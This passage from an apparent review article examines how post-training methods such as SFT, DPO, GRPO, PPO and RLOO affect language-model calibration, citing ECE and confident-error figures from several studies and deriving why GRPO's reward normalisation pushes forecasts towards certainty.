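The first remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary SFT with the correct letter as the target. Xiao and colleagues tried adding an explicit calibration penalty but dropped it because the results were similar with and without it. They trained adapters for five epochs on 3,000 questions from the same three sources as the test questions.

The second, regularised CFT (RCFT), aims for higher accuracy. It keeps the penalty and also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. In each epoch, the algorithm sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option. The share it answers correctly in each bin becomes the target for that confidence. For example, if the model is right on 65% of the questions in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the penalty pulls its confidence on them towards 0.65.

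The table gives ECE for the top answer, first on the 2,000 test questions and then on ARC-Challenge, which none of the training questions came from.

| Model | Released | Temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.024 / 0.069 | 0.090 / 0.081 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.047 / 0.067 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.054 / 0.023 | 0.099 / 0.078 |
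| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.065 / 0.042 | 0.098 / 0.073 |

CFT lowered ECE by 65 to 88% on the familiar question types and raised accuracy by one to four percentage points. It also did little harm to conversation, with GPT-4 judging the CFT model's responses better than the original's in 46 to 62% of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues conclude that preference-trained models are usually in the calibratable regime. The drop in ECE fits the maximum-likelihood argument, since CFT applies log loss to the same probability that ECE measures. It doesn't show that DPO caused the miscalibration, because the same training could repair a model that was overconfident for some other reason.

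The evidence for RCFT is weaker. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu's accuracy on the familiar question types from 62% to 83%, but on ARC-Challenge only from 78% to 80%, the same as CFT. The 21-point gain came from 3,000 examples and barely carried over to another science test, which is surprising. Overlap between training and test questions could explain this pattern, but so could learning specific to the sources of the familiar questions.

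The penalty itself did little to improve calibration at the weight Xiao and colleagues chose. Compared with the same training without the penalty, ECE stayed within 0.002 on three models and fell from 0.122 to 0.047 on the fourth, Vicuna-7B. Accuracy dropped on all four, by 3 to 23 points. At a smaller weight, ECE was higher than with no penalty. With the penalty alone and no answers to learn from, the models reached a very low ECE by guessing, with about 25% accuracy.

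### Confident errors after each training stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report figures for the separate training stages. They asked models 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and defined a *confident error* as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and agreed that 98.6% were real mistakes rather than faults in the automatic marking.

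Five released instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their pre-trained versions. Huang and colleagues then looked at two model lineages whose developers had published intermediate checkpoints. In the table, entropy is for the first token of the response, and the last column is calculated from the paper's rates of confident right and wrong answers.

| Lineage and stage | First-token entropy | Confident errors | Confident answers that are right |
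|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pre-trained | 3.15 | 186 | 94% |
| after SFT | 1.98 | 13 | 86% |
| after DPO (Zephyr) | 0.70 | 655 | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained | 3.63 | 63 | 96% |
| after SFT (Tülu 3) | 2.82 | 258 | 92% |
| after DPO | 2.15 | 621 | 88% |
| after right-or-wrong reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 852 | 87% |

An entropy of 3.63 is equivalent to choosing among about 38 equally likely tokens, and an entropy of 1.94 to choosing among seven. In the Llama lineage, entropy fell most during SFT, which also quadrupled confident errors. DPO then multiplied these errors by 2.4, and reinforcement learning multiplied them by 1.4.

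Counting only the confident errors overstates the damage to calibration, because confident right answers also rose, from 6% to 25% of all questions. The last column corrects for this. A calibrated model would be right on at least 95% of the answers in this range. The pre-trained Llama met that standard, but the model fell further below it with each later stage of training.

In the Mistral lineage, the increase from 13 to 655 confident errors reflects answer length more than DPO. The SFT model replied in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" or "official" kept the average token probability below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, that model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the pre-trained model's 1,341. First-token entropy avoids the averaging problem, but when a model answers in sentences, its first token may be only "The", which has little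 to do with the answer. Answers in the Llama lineage stayed at about three tokens throughout, so its figures are easier to compare. The direction of the Mistral result still agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO versions of Mistral-7B.

### How much of the increase is due to DPO?

*The Alignment Paradox* describes post-training as a "primary driver" of confident errors and its series of checkpoints as a "causal ladder". The checkpoints can't support these causal claims, because the data and the objective changed together at every stage. In the Llama lineage, SFT used a mixture of 940,000 examples, DPO used preference pairs, and reinforcement learning used tasks with automatic checks. Changing only the examples might have affected the results as much, as it did for SFT in the label-smoothing experiments. Reinforcement learning also started from the DPO model, so the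 effect of applying it directly to the SFT model is unknown.

Prompt format matters more than the paper suggests. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to the changed weights, because instruction-tuned models still made more of these errors than pre-trained ones even without the chat template. For Llama-3-8B, however, the pre-trained model made 18 confident errors, while the tuned model made 637 with the template and 108 without it. Removing the template therefore eliminated about 85% of the increase, compared with about two thirds for Qwen3-8B and about half for Mistral-7B. The comparison is inexact because the pre-trained models' prompts included two worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts without the template included none.

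The paper's own training run, which started from one checkpoint and used one dataset, is a better test of DPO. One epoch on 3,000 preference pairs raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's confident errors from 1,615 to 1,641 and its ECE from 0.357 to 0.378. Both changes are far smaller than those between the released SFT and DPO checkpoints. However, the run was short and the starting model already made many confident errors, so the result may understate DPO's effect on a fresh SFT model.

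Weaker anchoring to the reference model (lower $\beta$) made the effect larger, as expected from DPO's optimum. In a separate comparison, ECE after one epoch was 0.370 at $\beta = 0.2$, 0.377 at 0.1 and 0.389 at 0.05. Longer training had a much stronger effect than lowering $\beta$. After eight epochs, the model made 2,409 confident errors and its accuracy had dropped from 47.8% to 43.8%.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to DPO's loss, which always falls a little more when the model favours the preferred output more strongly, with no upper limit. They prove this for a single pair and conclude that the model's first-token probability must approach 1. That conclusion doesn't follow from the loss alone, because the average loss has a finite optimum when judges disagree, and the two outputs in a pair may not be the model's two most likely answers.

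Their remedy, which tests the idea more directly, caps the difference in DPO's implied rewards and lowers the cap when the reference model is uncertain. With the highest cap, 3.8, a pair stops contributing to training once the model predicts the judge's choice with a probability of about 0.98. After eight epochs, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than standard DPO, and its accuracy was still 47.6%. The data, starting model and number of epochs were the same, so the change in the loss caused the difference. But the cap also stops training on pairs the model has already learned, so stopping early might give some of the same benefit.

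None of these runs tests squeezing, because Huang and colleagues report entropies and margins between the top two tokens, but not how the probabilities of the preferred answers changed. The paper's absolute figures also need caution. In the main table, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after instruction tuning, but in the breakdown by question set it rises on both sets, so comparisons within a single table are safer than comparisons between tables.

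### What a temperature can repair in DPO models

Temperature scaling would completely undo DPO's overconfidence in one special case, where the starting model is calibrated between two answers, the same model is the DPO reference, and the judges prefer each answer exactly as often as it is right. At the optimum, DPO multiplies the log odds on every question by $1 + 1/\beta$, which is 11 at $\beta = 0.1$. Dividing the log odds by a temperature of 11 would then restore the original probabilities.

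Judges rarely behave like this. If they always choose the more common answer, the differences in the model's confidence between questions disappear permanently, as they do with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. If they respond to style, the model's ranking of the answers can change. For instance, suppose illness A is right 70% of the time and illness B 30%, but judges prefer B's answer in 60% of pairs because it reads better. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model goes from giving A a probability of 0.70 to giving B a probability of 0.96. Raising the temperature can lower the 0.96 towards 0.5, but no further, and B remains the top answer.

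Xiao and colleagues' results fall between these cases. Fitting a temperature to each model cut ECE by 42 to 60% on the familiar question types. Since a single temperature can always match average confidence to average accuracy on the data used to fit it, the remaining error suggests that different questions needed different corrections. On ARC-Challenge, temperatures fitted on other data cut ECE by 74% for Vicuna-7B, 25% for Mistral-7B and 12% for Olmo2-7B. The last two, which are the clearest examples of DPO training, benefited least.

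How temperature scaling compares with CFT depends on the ECE measure. On the familiar question types, CFT had the lower ECE for the top answer, but temperature scaling had the lower classwise ECE on all four models (0.036 against 0.080 for Olmo2-7B). On ARC-Challenge, CFT had the lower classwise ECE on three of the four models. Temperature scaling is therefore competitive with CFT when the questions resemble those used to set the temperature, and it needs no retraining.

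In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the same four models and start from this failure to transfer. They suggest three possible causes: a single number may be too crude a correction, no single temperature may suit the model while its weights stay fixed, and the temperature may overfit the labelled questions used to set it. Their method, CALM, gives each token its own temperature and score adjustment, and chooses these during fine-tuning to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions. Ordinary log loss on the training questions keeps the model accurate. Jin and colleagues report particular gains on unfamiliar types of question. But maximising entropy always lowers confidence, so the method relies on the model already being overconfident.

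Even a well-chosen temperature does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC for confidence of 0.612 before DPO and 0.564 after it. Sampling at a higher temperature also doesn't reliably recover the right answers. When they resampled answers to questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct had confidently gotten wrong, using a temperature of 1, the correct answer appeared only about 12% of the time.

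## GRPO, PPO and RLOO trained to forecast chance events

Bereket and Leskovec compared several algorithms under the same reward, so differences in calibration can be traced to the algorithm. Their models output a probability $s$ that a yes-or-no event will happen, and the reward is $\ln s$ if it happens and $\ln(1-s)$ if it doesn't. Because this is a proper scoring rule, maximising the reward should make the model calibrated, but this happened with PPO and not with standard GRPO.

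### Four estimates of the same advantage

The experiments compared PPO, standard GRPO, GRPO without group normalisation, and RLOO, which differ in how they estimate the advantage. PPO relies on its value model, while RLOO samples $G$ outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Suppose three outputs state 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.511, −0.357 and −0.223. The first two average −0.434, so the RLOO advantage of "0.8" is +0.211. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true advantage on average, because RLOO compares each output's reward only with the rewards of the other outputs.

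GRPO without normalisation subtracts the average of all three rewards, which gives +0.140, or two thirds of the RLOO value. The ratio is always $(G-1)/G$, so the two methods differ only in step size. Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the three rewards, 0.118, which gives +1.19.

### The two tasks

The synthetic task has 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category has a true rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the answer to each question in it is yes with that probability. The "language model" is only a table of adjustable numbers that set the probability of each of 99 output tokens in each category. The tokens stand for forecasts from 0.01 to 0.99. Because the true rates are known and the table can represent any forecast, a large error must come from the training.

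The other task uses Qwen3-4B and data from a published experiment that reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes in cells, one gene at a time. Each prompt names one of these genes and uses 15 marker genes to describe a pattern of gene activity. The model states how likely it is, from 1 to 99%, that reducing the named gene's activity strongly affects that pattern. Strong effects are rare in the original experiment, but Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that half of the examples have one. The test questions are about genes that did not appear in training.

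In the table, ECE compares the stated probability of "yes" with how often the answer was yes. AUROC measures how well that probability separates "yes" cases from "no" cases, rather than right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Algorithm | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
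| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the synthetic task, the GRPO-trained model output 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. These forecasts fall on the correct side of one half 75.1% of the time, so the model's ECE is 0.99 − 0.751 = 0.239. AUROC dropped because the forecasts no longer distinguish, for example, a category with a true rate of 55% from one with a rate of 95%.

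If all of the calibration error on the gene task was overconfidence, an accuracy of 67% and an ECE of 0.292 imply that the GRPO-trained model gave its favoured outcome a probability of about 96% on average. GRPO's reward on validation questions began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late checkpoint as the other three algorithms to see what it converged to. The other three had their highest validation reward at that checkpoint. A developer who stopped GRPO when its validation reward peaked would probably get a better-calibrated model than the table suggests.

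### What dividing by the standard deviation does

An event happens only once, so GRPO scores every output in a group against the same outcome. The standard deviation of the rewards then depends on what that outcome was. Let $p$ be the true rate and $r(s,1)$ and $r(s,0)$ the rewards for stating $s$ when the event does and doesn't happen. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the model's average rewards in those two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviations. The true advantage of stating $s$ is

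$$A(s) = p\,[r(s,1) - \mu_1] + (1-p)\,[r(s,0) - \mu_0].$$

For large groups, GRPO's average estimate is approximately

$$\hat{A}(s) = \frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,[r(s,1) - \mu_1] + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,[r(s,0) - \mu_0].$$

If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ were equal, the division would change only the step size, but they usually differ. For example, if an event has a true rate of 0.7 and a model states 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 equally often, $\sigma_1$ is 0.118 and $\sigma_0$ is 0.284.

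| Statement | Reward above average if yes | Reward above average if no | True advantage | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.147 | +0.327 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | +0.007 | +0.039 | +0.017 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | +0.140 | −0.366 | −0.012 | +0.45 |

The true advantages favour stating 0.7. Stating 0.8 gains 0.140 in 70% of cases and loses 0.366 in the other 30%, which is a small net loss. Division turns the gain into 1.19 and the loss into 1.29. Because these are almost equal and the gain comes more than twice as often, 0.8 now looks like the best statement by a wide margin. The log-likelihood reward encourages honest forecasts because it penalises confident misses heavily, and normalisation removes most of that penalty.

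*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias as a change in the event's apparent probability. Its formula assigns a weight of $p/\sigma_1$ to the event happening and $(1-p)/\sigma_0$ to it not happening, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the example the weights are 5.96 and 1.06, so GRPO trains the model as if the event happened 85% of the time.

The bias can occur even with only two outputs per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that normalisation then keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If an event happens 70% of the time and the two outputs state 0.7 and 0.8, the output stating 0.8 gets the higher reward 70% of the time, even though 0.7 is the correct probability.

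### Why the bias grows

This bias disappears when the model states every probability from 0.01 to 0.99 equally often, because $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are then equal. Bereket and Leskovec simulated three stages of training for a true rate of 0.7. GRPO's estimates were close to the true advantages when the model's stated probabilities were evenly spread. The estimates were biased towards overconfident statements once the model had concentrated near 0.7, and the bias was stronger when the model was already overconfident.

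An approximation shows where this leads. Suppose the model's statements cluster closely around some value $m$. The slope of $\ln s$ there is $1/m$, and the slope of $\ln(1-s)$ is $-1/(1-m)$, so $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ is about $m/(1-m)$. Putting this ratio into Ye and colleagues' formula gives the forecast $t$ towards which GRPO pushes the model:

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

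For a true rate of 0.7, the odds of the target are always 7/3 times the odds of the model's present statement:

| Model's present statement | Statement GRPO pushes towards |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.93 | 0.97 |

The target rises as the model's stated probabilities approach it, so they keep rising until they reach the highest value available. For a model that starts near 0.5, the early steps are in the right direction, which may be why GRPO's validation reward on the gene task rose before it fell.

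The same approximation explains why GRPO ended at 0.01 or 0.99 in every synthetic category. When the stated probabilities are close together, a "yes" raises the normalised advantage of a slightly higher one by as much as a "no" lowers it, so training pushes the stated probability towards the more frequent outcome. It therefore ends at 0.99 even for an event with a true rate of 51%, though more slowly than for one with a rate of 90%. Normalisation in effect turns a proper scoring rule into a right-or-wrong reward, which leads to certainty under any of the four algorithms.

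Bereket and Leskovec found similar biases when they simulated a reward based on the Brier score, and suggest that other proper scoring rules behave the same way. The approximation supports this suggestion for yes-or-no events. Under any smooth proper scoring rule, the expected reward is flat at the true probability, so the two slopes at $m$ must have the ratio $m/(1-m)$.

Ye and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, normalisation can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another, so the bias is not always towards overconfidence. It sharpens the forecast if rewards within the group vary less for the likelier outcomes.

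### Forecasting studies that dropped normalisation

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem with real events three months before *Uncalibrated Reasoning* appeared. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The prompts included news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. Two of the training runs differed only in whether they divided by the standard deviation.

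With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without normalisation, the share was 7.9%. Extreme forecasts can be justified if the outcomes are nearly certain, so these shares alone don't measure calibration. But standard GRPO also gave a 0% probability to events that were merely unlikely, such as a politician saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in one appearance.

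Removing normalisation sometimes made the model mix Chinese and English or break off into fragments, so Turtel and colleagues penalised such text when they scaled training up to 110,000 questions. The resulting model, trained without normalisation, had an ECE of 0.054 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.089 for the model before training and 0.043 for market prices. They also trained a model with ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Averaging seven of its forecasts per question gave an ECE of 0.062.

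*AlphaBet* contains the most direct replication on a large model. Ye and colleagues trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast Polymarket events at several dates before each was settled. The test events had about eight possible outcomes on average. For each of two rewards, Brier and log-likelihood, they trained the model with and without normalisation and kept everything else the same. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

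| Reward used in training | Brier score with normalisation | Without | Unusable forecasts with normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Each run produced 3,188 forecasts, and each unusable forecast received the worst possible score, 2. By simple arithmetic, the gap in the first row would be about 0.04 instead of 0.09 without the unusable forecasts. They make almost no difference in the second row. The model trained on log-likelihood with normalisation scored 0.779, worse than the untrained model (0.731) and about the same as giving every outcome an equal probability (0.771).

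Normalisation had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most probable was the right one. Ye and colleagues split the Brier score into its components and found that most of the worsening was in reliability, which measures miscalibration, and that the normalised models were too confident. The confidence intervals Ye and colleagues report cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so repeating the experiment with different random seeds would help. Still, the effect has now appeared in a table of numbers and in language models with 4, 14 and 106 billion parameters, and under two scoring rules.

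Other forecasting projects have also used GRPO without normalisation. Ye and colleagues list OpenForecaster, a 2025 system trained on questions that a language model wrote from news articles, as one example. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents trained by GRPO on a Brier reward became better forecasters over eight days of training. This doesn't settle whether normalisation is harmless, because a model's Brier score can improve as it gets better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, even if its forecasts are biased.

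Normalisation matters less when the answers don't depend on chance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing normalisation improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free, as they are when a program checks a mathematical answer. Developers who tuned GRPO on mathematics would therefore have had little reason to notice the problem.

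### Clipping and calibration

Clipping, which discards some updates, may also bias PPO and GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec tested this on the synthetic task. They first trained with each algorithm using one update per batch, where clipping has no effect. They then used ten updates per batch, with a clipping threshold of either 0.2 or 0.001.

| Algorithm | ECE, one update | Ten updates, threshold 0.2 | Ten updates, threshold 0.001 |
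|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| GRPO without normalisation | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Making ten updates per batch raised ECE by at most 0.003, and changing the clipping threshold made no difference to ECE at three decimal places. A threshold of 0.001 is a severe test because clipping cuts off further gains once a token's probability has changed by 0.1%. But clipping never affects the first update in each batch, so a very tight threshold mostly cancels the later updates and makes the run resemble training with one update per batch.

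On the gene task, all four algorithms used clipping with eight updates per batch, and three of them produced calibrated models. A real language model can therefore be calibrated after training with ordinary clipping, but Bereket and Leskovec varied the clipping threshold only for the synthetic model.

### Clipping and entropy

Other experiments show that clipping strongly affects entropy, which might seem to contradict this result. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a right-or-wrong reward. They varied the lower and upper clipping limits separately. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

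| Lower limit | Upper limit | Entropy after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| none | none | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Raising the upper limit from 0.20 to 0.28 left the model with 30 times as much entropy and nearly the same accuracy. A higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain more probability when they turn out well, and a tighter lower limit makes them lose less when they turn out badly. With both limits at 0.20, entropy was 0.118 after training with one update per batch and 0.018 after training with four.

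*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast for the lower limit, with entropy rising throughout training at 0.1 and falling rapidly towards zero at 0.2 or above. Some developers now use clipping to control entropy. For example, *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) proposes wider limits for unlikely tokens and narrower ones for likely tokens.

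Clipping also restricts how fast entropy can change. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, the lower limit is the largest fraction by which one round of PPO can reduce entropy, and the upper limit is the largest fraction by which it can raise it. With both limits at 0.2, entropy can change by at most 20% per round, but it could still fall by 89% in ten rounds. Real updates can exceed these bounds, because clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further but doesn't stop other updates from moving it.

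### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The entropy of a model's stated probabilities is a different property from their calibration. Suppose one model always writes "70%" and another writes "65%", "70%" and "75%" with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The first has an entropy of zero and the second an entropy of 1.04 nats, yet both state 70% on average. Normalisation changes the average stated probability, while clipping can change the spread without changing the average.

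The synthetic model may also lack the feature that gives clipping its effect on entropy. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, the direction of the effect depends on a few tokens holding most of the probability. This is the case in pre-trained language models, but it might not be in a table of 99 adjustable numbers. The paper's analysis leaves out group normalisation, so the effect doesn't depend on it.

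Clipping is more likely to affect the answer probability under a right-or-wrong reward, where the model's confidence is the probability it gives to an answer and so falls as entropy rises. *Revisiting Entropy* provides indirect evidence for this. After ordinary GRPO, the model gave higher average token probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses, and the gap between them narrowed. A term that rewarded entropy reduced both effects, and one that penalised entropy strengthened them.

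That experiment changed the entropy term but not the clipping limits, and it compared the probabilities of whole responses without computing ECE. It therefore supports only one of the argument's two steps, from entropy to confidence, while the clipping experiments support the other. A direct test would train a language model on a right-or-wrong reward at several clipping limits and measure the ECE of its answers. The runs would need to be long, because clipping can delay certainty without preventing it.

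## One model trained with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie and colleagues at Amazon measured ECE after training on a right-or-wrong reward, which the clipping experiments didn't do. In *Know When You're Wrong*, published in March 2026, they trained copies of one language model with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same questions and compared the copies' calibration. They conclude that SFT produces calibrated confidence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO cause overconfidence. Their figures support the claim about SFT much better than the claim about the other three methods.

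### Training and measurement

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a released chat model with four billion parameters. Four of the seven tasks require a label: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, AG News (sorting news articles into four topics) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text). The other three, which require a written answer, are GSM8K, TriviaQA answered from memory, and TriviaQA answered with up to five retrieved documents.

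Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the normalised answer probability on the classification tasks and as self-evaluation confidence on the written answers, so an average over all seven tasks mixes two measures.

The training set had 35,000 examples, 5,000 per task. Some were self-evaluation questions, in which the model saw one of its own answers and had to say whether it was right. SFT trained the model to imitate the correct verdict, GRPO gave it a reward of 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and DPO trained it to prefer the correct verdict to the wrong one.

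Each method ran for 1,600 steps, but the amount of data differed. SFT used 32 examples per step, which came to about one and a half passes through the training set. DPO used 16 pairs per step and didn't complete one pass. GRPO sampled eight outputs per prompt, with a clipping limit of 0.2 and a KL penalty of only 0.001. DPO used $\beta = 0.05$.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
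| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT cut average ECE by 79% and improved both ECE and AUROC on every task. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE on every task, but by much less. Xie and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Later in the paper, they acknowledge the lower ECE and attribute it to higher accuracy.

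AUROC doesn't show general damage either. GRPO left the average almost unchanged: AUROC fell on AG News (from 0.750 to 0.700) and rose on all three written-answer tasks. DPO lowered the average, but nearly all the drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Over the other six tasks, the average was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. Only 6% of the DPO model's GSM8K answers were wrong, so its AUROC there depends on few errors.

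### Better answers with the same confidence

Xie and colleagues sorted each task's answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size and published the accuracy and average confidence of each group. The next table gives averages for the four classification tasks, calculated from those figures.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.5% | 82.0% | 0.165 |
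| After SFT | 88.2% | 88.7% | 0.022 |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 85.5% | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 99.4% | 87.5% | 0.120 |

As Xie and colleagues argue, ECE fell under GRPO and DPO because both methods made the model more accurate and left it almost certain of every answer. On BoolQ, the GRPO model answered 87.7% of questions correctly. Its ECE was 0.120, close to the 0.123 it would have had if it had been completely certain of every answer.

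But the model was almost as certain before this training. Its average confidence could rise by at most 1.5 percentage points, and it rose by 0.9. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether GRPO and DPO make a model overconfident.

The claim gets some support from the least confident tenth of answers, where confidence had more room to rise. Averaged over the four classification tasks, the starting model's confidence in these answers was 85%, and 48% of them were right. After GRPO, the least confident tenth had a confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 55%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 37 points to 39 under GRPO and to 40 under DPO. After SFT, confidence in this group was 56% and accuracy was 55%.

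### A switch near 50% on TriviaQA

The self-evaluation results on TriviaQA look quite different. For questions answered from memory, the table shows the third through seventh of ten groups, ordered from least to most confident. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, followed by its average confidence.

| Group | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 24%, 0.23 | 15%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 | 18%, 0.00 |
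| Fourth | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 | 27%, 0.00 |
| Fifth | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 | 42%, 0.29 |
| Sixth | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 | 62%, 1.00 |
| Seventh | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 |

The GRPO model had too little confidence in the weaker half of its answers and too much in the stronger half. It was almost certain that the answers in its fourth and fifth groups were wrong, although 30% of the fourth group and 44% of the fifth were right. It was almost certain that the answers in its sixth group were right, although a third of them were wrong.

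On this task, GRPO lowered the model's average confidence from 72% to 50%, while its accuracy stayed at 54%. Underconfidence accounts for about 0.12 of the GRPO model's ECE of 0.191. After DPO, average confidence and accuracy were both 53%, but the ECE was still 0.172 because the model was overconfident in one half and underconfident in the other. Neither GRPO nor DPO left the model overconfident on average.

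A right-or-wrong reward would be expected to produce this pattern, because always giving the likelier verdict earns the most reward, as in the two-illness example. If the model can't tell a group of answers apart, its best policy is to say "Yes" to all of them when more than half are right and "No" to all of them when fewer than half are. A weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, barely makes this switch more gradual. With that penalty, if 51% of the answers are right, the optimal odds of "Yes" are $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times the starting odds.

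DPO's optimum also switches between "No" and "Yes" near 50%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of "Yes" rise by a factor of about 18,000 if "Yes" is the preferred verdict for 62% of the answers, and fall by a factor of about 640 if it is preferred for 42%.

Xie and colleagues noticed that after GRPO the jump in confidence came at an accuracy of about 50%, but they treat this as a curiosity. In the starting model, the jump came at a much lower accuracy, between the groups with 24% and 34% right answers. GRPO improved the model's judgement as measured by the reward. If each group's average confidence counts as a "Yes" above 0.5 and as a "No" below it, the starting model's judgements were right about 72% of the time, the GRPO model's about 80%, and the SFT model's about 83%. The SFT model's confidence was also calibrated.

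The switch from low to high confidence is less exact when the model has documents to consult. The GRPO model then gave a confidence of 0.02 to a group in which 53% of answers were right, and 0.97 to the next group, in which 77% were right. Exact agreement is unlikely because each group mixes questions of different difficulty. The proportion of right and wrong answers in the self-evaluation training data would also affect where the switch falls.

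### Gaps in the evidence

Xie and colleagues didn't train a model with PPO. They include it in their conclusion because PPO and GRPO both weight updates by an advantage, but PPO produced calibrated forecasts when Bereket and Leskovec used a proper scoring rule as the reward. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, an October 2026 paper on the stated confidence of six frontier models, repeats the claim about PPO, citing Xie and colleagues for a "mechanistic account" of overconfidence under PPO, GRPO and DPO.

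Xie and colleagues' statement that GRPO was the last stage of the starting model's training is also uncertain. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers used GRPO on their flagship models but trained the smaller ones, including the 4B model, by distillation. The small model first imitated answers from larger Qwen3 models, then wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger model's token probabilities on them. A model trained this way copies the larger model's confidence, so its overconfidence could still come indirectly from reinforcement learning.

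The 2507 checkpoint is a later release and may have been trained differently. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that the Qwen team used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train "the latest Qwen3 models", which may include this checkpoint.

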